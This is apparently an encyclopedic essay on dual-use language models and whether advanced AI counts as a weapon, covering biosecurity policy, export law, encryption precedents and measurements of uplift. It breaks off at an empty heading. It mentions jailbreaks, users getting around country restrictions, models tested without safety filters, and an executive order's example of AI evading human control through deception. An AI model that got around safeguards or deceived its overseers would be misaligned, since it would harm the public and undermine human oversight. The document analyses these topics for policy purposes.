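# Dual-use language models and the argument for treating advanced AI as a weapon

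## What "dual use" means for language models

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A tool that finds flaws in software is a simple example. The people who maintain a web browser can use it to find and repair mistakes in the code that would let an outsider take over a user's computer, but an intruder can use it to find and exploit the same mistakes.

The most capable language models have abilities of this kind. Some writers conclude that advanced AI is in effect a powerful weapon, that states should restrict it as they would other such weapons, and that the companies building it are responsible for what it makes possible. Their argument starts from the phrase "dual use", which is much older than these models and has more than one meaning.

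### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Further training turns that skill into more useful ones, such as answering questions or writing code. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on such models. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

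The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it, as distinct from the firms that build products on it and the people who use those products. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. Others publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter.

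A model becomes an agent when someone sets it up to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code. In the browser example, a model that only answers questions can comment on code that a person pastes in, while an agent can work through the whole program, test its guesses and return a list of what it finds.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, or monitor use for suspicious patterns. A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because anyone who has the downloaded file can run the model without the developer's account checks and monitoring, and can also retrain it.

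### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

In export law, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief on advanced AI, takes this meaning from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on arms and related goods. The US export rules define the term similarly, but add uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military ones.

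In research ethics, "dual use" refers to the contrast between benefit and harm, regardless of who is responsible for either. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) compares the two meanings of the term and adopts the research ethics meaning for its own proposal.

The meanings overlap in the worst cases, such as biological weapons, but differ elsewhere. A swindler who uses a model to write thousands of fraudulent letters causes harm without any military involvement, while a military hospital that schedules operations with the same model is putting it to a beneficial use. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which deals with biology, addresses the risk of confusion by warning that its use of "dual use" has no bearing on which regulations govern exports.

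### Dual-use research of concern

The research-ethics meaning took its present shape in the life sciences. In 2001 Australian researchers modified a mousepox virus to make mice infertile, hoping to control their numbers. The new strain killed the mice instead, including ones that had been vaccinated. The research had a legitimate purpose, but people worried that someone might apply the result to a human disease. The anthrax attacks in the United States that year made such worries harder to dismiss.

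The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink Report, described a "dual use" dilemma in biotechnology, in which the same techniques can improve human life or serve bioterrorism. The report proposed prior approval for seven types of risky experiment. According to the Online Ethics Center, the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions would have reviewed these experiments.

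Dual-use research has been hard to define. The US government set up an advisory board on biosecurity in 2004. Its charter, which the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* quotes, covered any biological research with a legitimate purpose that someone might misuse to threaten public health or national security. Almost all biology fits that description, so the term "dual-use research of concern" marks off a smaller class.

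By the time of its 2024 policy, the US Government had defined both dual-use research and a narrower category within it, dual-use research of concern. Dual-use research was legitimate research whose results could serve benevolent or harmful purposes. Dual-use research of concern was life-science research where one could reasonably anticipate that someone could misapply the results "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The narrower definition therefore adds two tests, which are how severe the harm would be and how little the results would need to be modified to cause it.

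The policy required lead researchers to check their work against lists of dangerous agents and outcomes, both when proposing a project and throughout it. If the work matched, they had to notify the funding agency and their institution, help weigh the risks against the benefits, and follow an approved plan for reducing the risks, including in how they communicated their results. If one of the listed outcomes arose during the project, they had to stop and report it. Institutions had to maintain a review body of at least five members, name a contact person, train staff, re-examine each plan at least once a year, and report breaches within 30 days. Work that received the dual-use label could still go ahead if it passed review.

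The people who would have had to apply the policy found it confusing. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but complained of undefined terms and missing guidance, and they expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. One said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". The participants were invited to a single workshop, so their views may not represent the profession as a whole.

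In May 2025, just as the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered its replacement. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July 2026 and does not define dual use. Its central category is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is roughly work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Federal money may not pay for such work. Researchers must attest in writing whether a proposal falls into the category, institutions must certify their applications and keep a review body, and a new independent panel examines doubtful cases. Anyone who finds midway that a project may fall into the category must halt it and notify the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

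Not all of the oversight procedures were in place at the start. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (28 July 2026) kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on pause until the agency had set its own requirements.

The 2026 prohibition does not cover purely computational research, including building models and software, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. For AI in biology, the US Government promised only an interagency group to monitor developments.

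### From pathogens to text generators

Ethicists applied the idea of dual use to language models before ChatGPT existed, when the systems at issue were text generators such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. They worried about automated fake news, invented product reviews and floods of posts simulating public opinion. They took from biology mainly a view of where to intervene. Misuse requires a chain of events: someone makes a discovery, a malicious person obtains it, and that person uses it effectively. Before the chain begins, researchers and funders can decline a project, or an ethics committee can review it. A panel of officials, computer scientists, security experts and ethicists can advise on publication. Later, detection tools and warier readers can limit the damage. The ethicists recommended acting along the whole chain instead of focusing only on the release decision.

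OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 while watching for misuse. Two master's students rebuilt the largest version and put it online before OpenAI released its own.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis went further and tried to apply the biological framework to AI, writing a counterpart for each of the seven categories of worrying experiment that the US biosecurity board drew up in 2007. For enhancing the harmful consequences of a biological agent, they substituted persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks. Disrupting immunity became text generation that outpaces fact-checking and content moderation. They concluded that research on powerful generative AI counts as dual-use research of concern, but said this did not mean it should stop.

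Some of the AI counterparts to the biological categories are loose. A pathogen's host range is the set of species it can infect, and the proposed equivalent is the falling cost of models, which widens the set of people able to misuse them. The point about cost is fair, but its similarity to host range is mostly in the wording. A bigger problem is that the biological categories pick out a small number of experiments from a vast field, while their AI versions describe language models in general. A reviewer who applied them would find nearly every model to be of concern and would not know which to examine first.

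The practical recommendations do not depend on the analogy. Developers should test models against standard benchmarks for deliberate abuse, have independent people probe them for unintended harm, and publish the results. They should check the quality of training data and put hidden watermarks in machine-written text. They should avoid filtering so heavily that the language becomes bland and critical topics disappear. Developers, users and everyone between them need agreed norms for sharing responsibility. Testing for abuse addresses the gravest misuse most directly, while watermarks and better data address deception and bias.

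Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that the rules for dual-use biology don't fully carry over to language models. The biology rules work because governments pay for the research and can attach conditions to the money. Private capital pays for most large language models, so governments can't control most of them this way. Benefits are also harder to weigh, because a developer may build a language model without a particular problem in mind, whereas a virologist can say what an experiment is for.

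### The definition in Executive Order 14110

US law did for a time have a definition made for AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, in October 2023, and it introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". A model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its training used broad data, as opposed to a collection assembled for one task.
- The training generally relied on self-supervision, in which a model learns from the data directly (by predicting the next word, for instance) without people labelling the examples.
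- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, which are in practice the same thing as weights.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets. The third was evading human control through deception or concealment, which differs from ordinary misuse because it doesn't require a malicious user.

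A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. The definition depended on the model's underlying abilities, including those that a little more work would bring out.

Only the condition about dangerous tasks concerns dual use. The other four describe a large general-purpose model, so they exclude a small program built solely to design biological molecules, even though such a program could be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the definition's legal force.

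For this reason, it is easy to confuse "general-purpose" with "dual-use", and people often confuse both with "military AI". General-purpose describes the breadth of what a system can do. The EU's AI Act places duties on general-purpose models but, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, does not call any AI model dual-use. Military AI is AI that armed forces build or adopt, such as software that detects targets or steers a drone. A target detector can be military and quite narrow, while the molecule-design program is narrow and dual-use but not military. A leading language model is general-purpose, is dual-use if its dangerous abilities are strong enough, and becomes part of a military system only if somebody puts it there. Whether any of these systems is legally a weapon is a separate question.

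### Why the label settles little

Calling a language model dual-use implies little by itself, because the term also covers ordinary objects such as kitchen knives. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite research that traces at least half of knife crimes to kitchen knives, yet they think it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They propose reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use.

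Severity is one thing the bare label "dual use" leaves out. An attacker with a knife can hurt only the people within reach, but software can run in thousands of copies, so even a modest harm may add up. How severe the harm must be is open to dispute. Those who apply the term to disinformation argue that the amount of harm matters and the mechanism does not. That seems right, though the lower the threshold, the closer the term comes to including ordinary tools such as kitchen knives.

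Ease of misuse is a separate consideration. The biologists' phrase about "no, or only minor, modification" and the executive order's clause on easily modified models both address it. An explanation of a general principle may be hard to misuse if acting on it takes years of laboratory practice, while a finished tool for breaking into computers is much easier to misuse. With language models, ease of misuse also depends on how hard it is to get past the safeguards, which can differ between a model behind a company's account checks and the same model as a download.

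Neither of these tests takes account of substitutes, meaning whatever else an attacker could have used. The physicist Leo Szilard agonised over whether to publish his work on the nuclear chain reaction, until a French group published a similar discovery and made the question moot. If a textbook, a search engine or a rival's open-weight model gives the same help, withholding one model achieves little. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the other means available. The 2024 biology definition made no such comparison. The executive order came closer, since a model cannot substantially lower a barrier that other tools have already removed. A model that repeats what free scanning software reports about a browser adds almost nothing to an intruder's chances, however serious the flaws. If it finds flaws that the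 scanners and most specialists miss, it adds a great deal, and the browser's maintainers have just as much reason to want it.

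## When a technology counts as a weapon

"Weapon", like "dual use", is an imprecise term, and people who disagree about whether advanced AI is a weapon are often applying different tests. Under a design test, a thing is a weapon if its makers built it to injure or destroy. Under a capability test, it is a weapon if it can do harm on a large enough scale, whatever its makers intended. Under a use test, it becomes a weapon when someone uses it to do harm or keeps it for that purpose. A nuclear warhead in a silo meets all three tests. A kitchen knife can meet only the use test, when someone attacks a person with it or keeps it for that purpose.

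The design, capability and use tests give different results for a language model. Developers build general models to be useful for many kinds of work, so these models fail the design test, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it for attacks, and the retrained version passes. Capability varies from model to model and has to be measured. The use test can classify each use but not the model itself, because a student may be using a set of weights to write an essay at the same moment that an intruder is using it for a break-in.

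The tests also apply at different times. A regulator can examine a model's design and capability before release, but can judge use only afterwards, unless evidence of intent turns up first. Anyone who wants to restrict general models before an attack therefore has to rely mainly on capability.

### Purpose and quantity in the weapons treaties

The two treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons rely mostly on purpose. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, states may not develop or keep biological agents unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies both the type and the amount, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. A laboratory may hold a small sample of a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, but holding far more than any vaccine programme could need would be illegal.

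Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The treaty also lists particular chemicals for inspections, but the definition isn't limited to them.

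Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, which is unrelated to general-purpose AI. Chlorine is the standard example. Factories use it in bulk, but it is a chemical weapon if someone releases it to hurt people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains when discussing an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The rule also covers chemicals not yet invented, which a fixed list could not.

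For munitions and delivery equipment, both treaties apply a design test instead. When another state reserved the right to decide which equipment the biological treaty covered, the United States objected and argued that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could be used only for the banned purpose, or that their makers intended them to be capable of it. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, comments that few items would meet these criteria.

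Neither treaty makes a general language model a weapon, because it is not a chemical or a microbe and nobody designed it to deliver one. The general-purpose criterion is also hard to apply to software. Quantity matters in the treaties partly because it is evidence of purpose, but everyone with a copy of a model's weights has the same file, so the amount they hold does not indicate what they plan to do with it.

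### Munitions and dual-use goods in US export law

Under US export law, the State Department controls munitions, and the Commerce Department controls most other sensitive goods, including dual-use ones. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the two systems differ. An exporter of munitions needs individual approval for a specific product and customer, while the dual-use rules mostly work by type of product and destination country. Officials applying the dual-use rules also consider whether foreign suppliers would fill the gap if the United States blocked a sale. The munitions law has no such provision, so officials can block a sale on military grounds even if the buyer will get the same thing elsewhere.

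Both labels cover more than their names suggest. "Munitions" in this legal sense includes many things that are, as Diffie and Landau put it, "neither explosive nor dangerous". The dual-use rules also cover purely civilian goods and some purely military ones that don't warrant the stricter munitions controls, according to *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, part of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulations.

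The test for what counts as a munition has changed. At the end of the 1980s, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* relied mainly on whether an item was "inherently military in character". A later wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy on designating and determining defense articles and services*, covered items that had been adapted or modified for a military application and had significant military or intelligence value. The version in force in June 2026, in the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, depends on capability. An item can qualify if it performs as well as something already on the munitions list or if officials determine that it gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The buyer's intended use is not a factor by itself.

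This is nearly the opposite of the chemical treaty, under which the holder's purpose can determine whether a chemical counts as a weapon. As worded, the American rule could apply to a language model that gave a large enough military advantage, without proof that its developer had built it for war. But when the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026, it used the Commerce Department's rules.

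### Four awkward cases

On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew airliners into buildings and killed nearly 3,000 people. The aircraft had the same design and destructive potential the day before, so only the use test explains why people describe them as weapons. Governments responded by strengthening cockpit doors and screening passengers more strictly, but kept treating airliners as civilian goods. Export officials had long faced a milder form of the problem, because Western air forces flew military derivatives of the Boeing 707 as tankers, transports and intelligence aircraft. The US government still let Boeing sell the civilian version abroad because trade required it. Officials looked at how an aircraft was configured and who was buying it.

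A chemical precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. It may be an ordinary industrial product. Even so, OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* includes precursors among its examples of chemical weapons, along with civilian items that someone uses or intends to use for chemical attack. The law therefore gives some support to people who want to call a contributing technology a weapon, since a precursor needs further work before it can cause the intended harm. But the classification depends on the holder's intentions. By the same reasoning, a model would be a weapon if a terrorist group held it but not if its developer did, which is a narrower conclusion than most advocates of the weapon comparison want.

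Intrusion software is software built to get past a computer's defences and take data or change how the machine runs. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls based on what a system was designed to do. The controls covered systems specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Security researchers protested that they build such tools and exchange them across borders to find and repair flaws. The design test had failed to separate attackers from defenders, because a tool that tests defences by breaking them is also designed to break them. In 2017 the members had to add exceptions based on purpose, which exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

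The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software probably wouldn't cover a general language model, since it wasn't specially designed for intrusion, even if it found more flaws than the tools they do cover. The controls also exclude software that is "generally available to the public", as the Centre for Future Generations notes. Open-weight models have the strongest claim to that exemption, although they are also the models whose use developers can monitor least.

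Hardly anyone would call a physics degree a weapon, although it teaches some of what a nuclear weapons designer needs to know and a few graduates go on to design nuclear weapons. The knowledge is general, and a graduate who wanted to build a bomb would still need years of specialised work, many colleagues and materials that states guard closely. The export rules of the 1990s exempted most software that was educational or came from fundamental research. Teaching can still fall under export rules, because showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay on the June 2026 restrictions, explains this rule.

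A university degree is the best comparison for people who think the weapon label is silly, because a language model also provides broad knowledge with many peaceful uses. The comparison weakens as models improve, because thousands of copies of a model can run at once and a capable agent can apply its knowledge immediately, whereas a degree takes years to earn and stays with one person, who may have scruples.

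### Encryption as a munition

The United States treated encryption software as a munition for decades. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, governments were almost the only buyers, and the United States classed all encryption as munitions, whatever its intended use. Officials feared that foreign governments, and later terrorists and drug smugglers, would use good encryption to hide their communications from American intelligence.

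By the 1970s banks and computer companies needed encryption too, and academics were publishing research on it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on publication. An expert committee recommended only that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers for comment. Export control was much more effective. Diffie and Landau argue that it kept products with strong encryption scarce even in the United States, although it did not forbid Americans to use them there. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a separate, stronger version for the home market was expensive and let foreign customers see that they were getting a worse product.

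Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, usually measured by the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key is roughly 65,000 times harder to break by trying every key. In 1992 the government agreed to streamline approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. An ordinary personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

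Comparing key length to a gun's calibre failed because a bank transferring a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as a general's. The export limits also fell behind demand. When the government freed most exports of 56-bit products in 1998, customers around the world already wanted 128-bit ones. The executive order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters for a dual-use foundation model carried a similar risk, because parameter count indicates dangerous ability only as long as the two remain correlated.

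President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions regime to the Commerce Department in late 1996, but many of the old restrictions still applied. For a while, the government made exporting easier for companies that agreed to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000, new rules allowed companies to export products of any key length to most non-government customers after a technical review. Controls remained on exports to states that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001).

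Several pressures led to the change. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, and foreign firms were ready to sell it. Programmers around the world were sharing source code that no single manufacturer controlled. A bill to loosen the rules had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, and the armed forces wanted to buy cheaper commercial products with good security. In the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a panel that included many former officials concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

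Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judge that they worked for forty of their fifty years, though people often describe the policy as futile. The controls failed once civilian need had grown and the software had become easy to get elsewhere.

### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein also challenged the controls in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to show that the rules drew an arbitrary line. They covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short output that is very hard to reverse, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption around such a function. The State Department told Bernstein that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export his paper, his source code or his instructions in English. It later dropped its objection to the paper. Because the rules treated putting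 encryption software online as an export, he needed a licence even to post the code.

Bernstein sued, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak, and American courts view such rules with great suspicion. The licence rule also gave officials almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

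The government replied that it was regulating what the software did, not what it expressed. The NSA advised controlling encryption "solely on the basis of what it does", which is a pure capability test. The majority answered that expression does not lose its protection because it has a practical function. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that very few people who wanted it were interested in the ideas.

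The ruling has no legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and then the government relaxed the rules and told Bernstein that he could post the code. Other courts adopted the reasoning. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security might sometimes outweigh that protection. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

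### How far the encryption precedent reaches

The majority in *Bernstein* emphasised that the decision was narrow. It covered source code, which people write and read, and left open the status of object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights resemble object code because even a skilled engineer cannot read meaning in their billions of numbers, and because their main purpose is to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein also argues that weights don't count as speech just because people can learn about the model by examining them, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who notes that handing over a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

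The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, disagrees. In its criticism of the June 2026 controls, it argues that free expression requires access to tools such as language models, and that export controls are especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. The two positions partly overlap, since Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on using models might violate users' rights, just as a ban on a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's code. Mark and Scher (2025) also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they regard limits on open release or paid access as a prior restraint.

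Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights. A model's source code and research papers are much closer to Snuffle than its weights are, and so are its answers, which are at least written in words. *Bernstein*'s objections to open-ended discretion and missing deadlines may be more useful to AI companies than its account of source code, since a licensing scheme for models could easily have the same faults.

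The practical lessons of encryption apply only partly to language models. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, and anyone could have retyped it. Training a leading model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, and the Centre for Future Generations points out that such hardware is easier to trace than software. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling who can build the most capable models than they had with encryption, but they lose most of that advantage once a developer publishes a model's weights. The dangers also differ, since officials feared encryption because it could hide an attacker's messages, whereas a language model might help with the attack itself.

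### Four roles in an attack

How close a model comes to being a weapon depends on what it contributes to an attack. It could contribute in at least four ways: by providing instructions, designing weapons, carrying out steps as an agent, or giving strategic power to whoever holds it.

A language model acting as an instructor explains things, answers questions and helps when a plan goes wrong, but the person still has to decide, obtain the materials and do the work. Much of the concern about novices and biological weapons, and many studies of uplift, involve this role. In ordinary speech, a dangerous instructor is an accomplice or a manual, not a weapon. Export law may treat it differently. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that officials have concentrated on chips and weights and largely neglected what models produce. A single answer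 could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item.

As a designer, a model would produce something new, such as a more harmful molecule or a program that exploits an unknown flaw. The product may well be a weapon, but the model is more like the laboratory that made it. The designer role matters most to the public-safety argument, which holds that states should restrict AI like a weapon because private users could do mass harm with it. That argument often compares AI with cars and guns. Filters and export rules depend on lists of known dangers, which new designs can make obsolete.

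An agent can carry out part of the attack itself. If someone directs an agent at a hospital's network and it breaks in and disables the machines, that person has chosen a target and launched the agent at it, much as one would a missile. This role comes closest to that of a weapon in the ordinary sense, and it gives the public-safety argument its strongest support. It also affects developers' moral and legal responsibility, because fewer human choices come between what they built and the harm. A general-purpose agent used this way is a weapon through its use, as the hijacked airliner was. An agent trained specifically to break into networks would also meet the design test.

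Strategic power is different in kind because it need not involve any particular attack. A state or company with far better models than its rivals might do research faster, plan more effectively and find more flaws in those rivals' computer systems, and so gain an advantage over them in almost everything. The state-control argument holds that a private company cannot be left in charge of a technology as powerful as nuclear weapons. Both that argument and export controls on chips and model weights rely on AI's role as a source of strategic power. A technology with that effect would resemble an industrial base or an army more than any single weapon, although it could matter more than either.

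## How much models add to an attacker's abilities

Anyone who wants to restrict models because of their capability has to measure their uplift, the difference they make to an attacker's chances.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A model's uplift is measured against the other means available to an attacker, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Almost any model gives a large uplift compared with having no information at all, but so does a public library. The uplift is smaller compared with a search engine and a shelf of textbooks, and it may be zero compared with a rival model of the same quality.

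Marginal risk is the extra harm to expect from adding one model to a world that already contains those alternatives. A simple formula gives its size:

*extra expected harm = number of attackers × increase in chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people a year attempt a mass-casualty attack and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. A new model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. That increase of 2 in 100,000 adds 1,000 × 0.00002 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year. In most years nobody would succeed, but a successful attack would happen about once every 33 years instead of once a century.

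Now suppose anyone can already download a free model that is just as capable. The attackers' chance is then already 3 in 100,000, so releasing the new model adds no expected deaths. If the free model is weaker and raises their chance only to 2 in 100,000, releasing the new one adds 100 expected deaths.

This way of counting can hide a large total. If ten developers, one after another, release models that each raise the chance by 0.2 in 100,000, each release adds only 20 expected deaths compared with the one before, but together they add 200. If two equally capable free models come out on the same day, each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have saved nobody.

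The formula also holds the number of attackers fixed, though an easier task may tempt more people to try. If the model in the example also raised the number of attackers to 1,500, expected deaths would rise from 100 a year to 450. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller wars might interact with AI, splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the same parts: how often people try, how often they succeed, and how bad a success is. It concludes that more such wars would probably increase the harm. Its most confident estimate is for the effect on how often attacks succeed. Its least certain is for biological attacks, where the real effect could be much higher or lower.

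Nobody could check numbers like these against the historical record, because a change from one attack a century to three would take many decades to notice. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence from experiments, tests of the models, and reports of attempted misuse.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public experiment on uplift in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, a sequence that models how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the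 trial was a common research tool and not dangerous.

The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked on their devices. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous biology requests, so the trial measured how much they could help someone who had got past those safeguards. Participants knew the goal of each task but had no instructions for reaching it, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

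Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This result is no evidence of uplift, but it is only weak evidence against uplift because so few people in either group succeeded.

The partial results favoured the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 80% to 63% and did reach significance, but this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so the groups may differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models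 succeeded at 21 of those steps.

Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. If the same ratios applied to the whole attack in the invented example, the central estimate would mean 42 extra expected deaths a year, and the top of the range would mean 162. An effect that looks modest in a laboratory could therefore matter a great deal if the harm is severe enough, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

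The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but both groups did far worse. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial like this would therefore miss a tripling, as in the invented example, about one time in four.

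One reason the models didn't help more is that in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

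The trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous process, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. However, participants had only four hours of training in using language models, while a determined attacker could practise for months. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for newer ones.

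### Newer models and biology

The trial's result surprised people partly because models at the time did well on written tests. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* cites a study in which several leading models outperformed human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, and takes this as a sign that models could help novices with dangerous experiments. Hong and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gap. Experts write the questions in such tests, with the correct terms and relevant details, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

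This explanation is only partly reassuring about later models, because a better model makes fewer mistakes for the novice to miss and can prompt the novice for missing details. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* mentions a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that models able to work out why an experiment failed could speed up non-state groups' efforts to obtain biological agents. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with the models of late 2026.

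Developers have instead relied mainly on their own tests, which they compare with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

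Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on people caught misusing the company's models, says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research. For current models, Anthropic considers the evidence "no longer certain" and has added stronger safeguards as a precaution. A decision to add safeguards may therefore mean only that the developer could no longer rule out the danger, and it does not measure how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities.

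The September report also describes five cases of biologists using Claude for work that could support either medicine or weapons. All of them got around Anthropic's restrictions on which countries may use its models. In one case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system, which took about an hour. In another, the filters limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help over thousands of messages.

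These users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. Their cases provide little evidence about whether a novice could make something dangerous by following a model's instructions. They show that trained people find the models useful enough to hide their location to get access, but using a model for paperwork and data analysis doesn't mean they need it to make something dangerous. Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

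### Finding and exploiting software flaws

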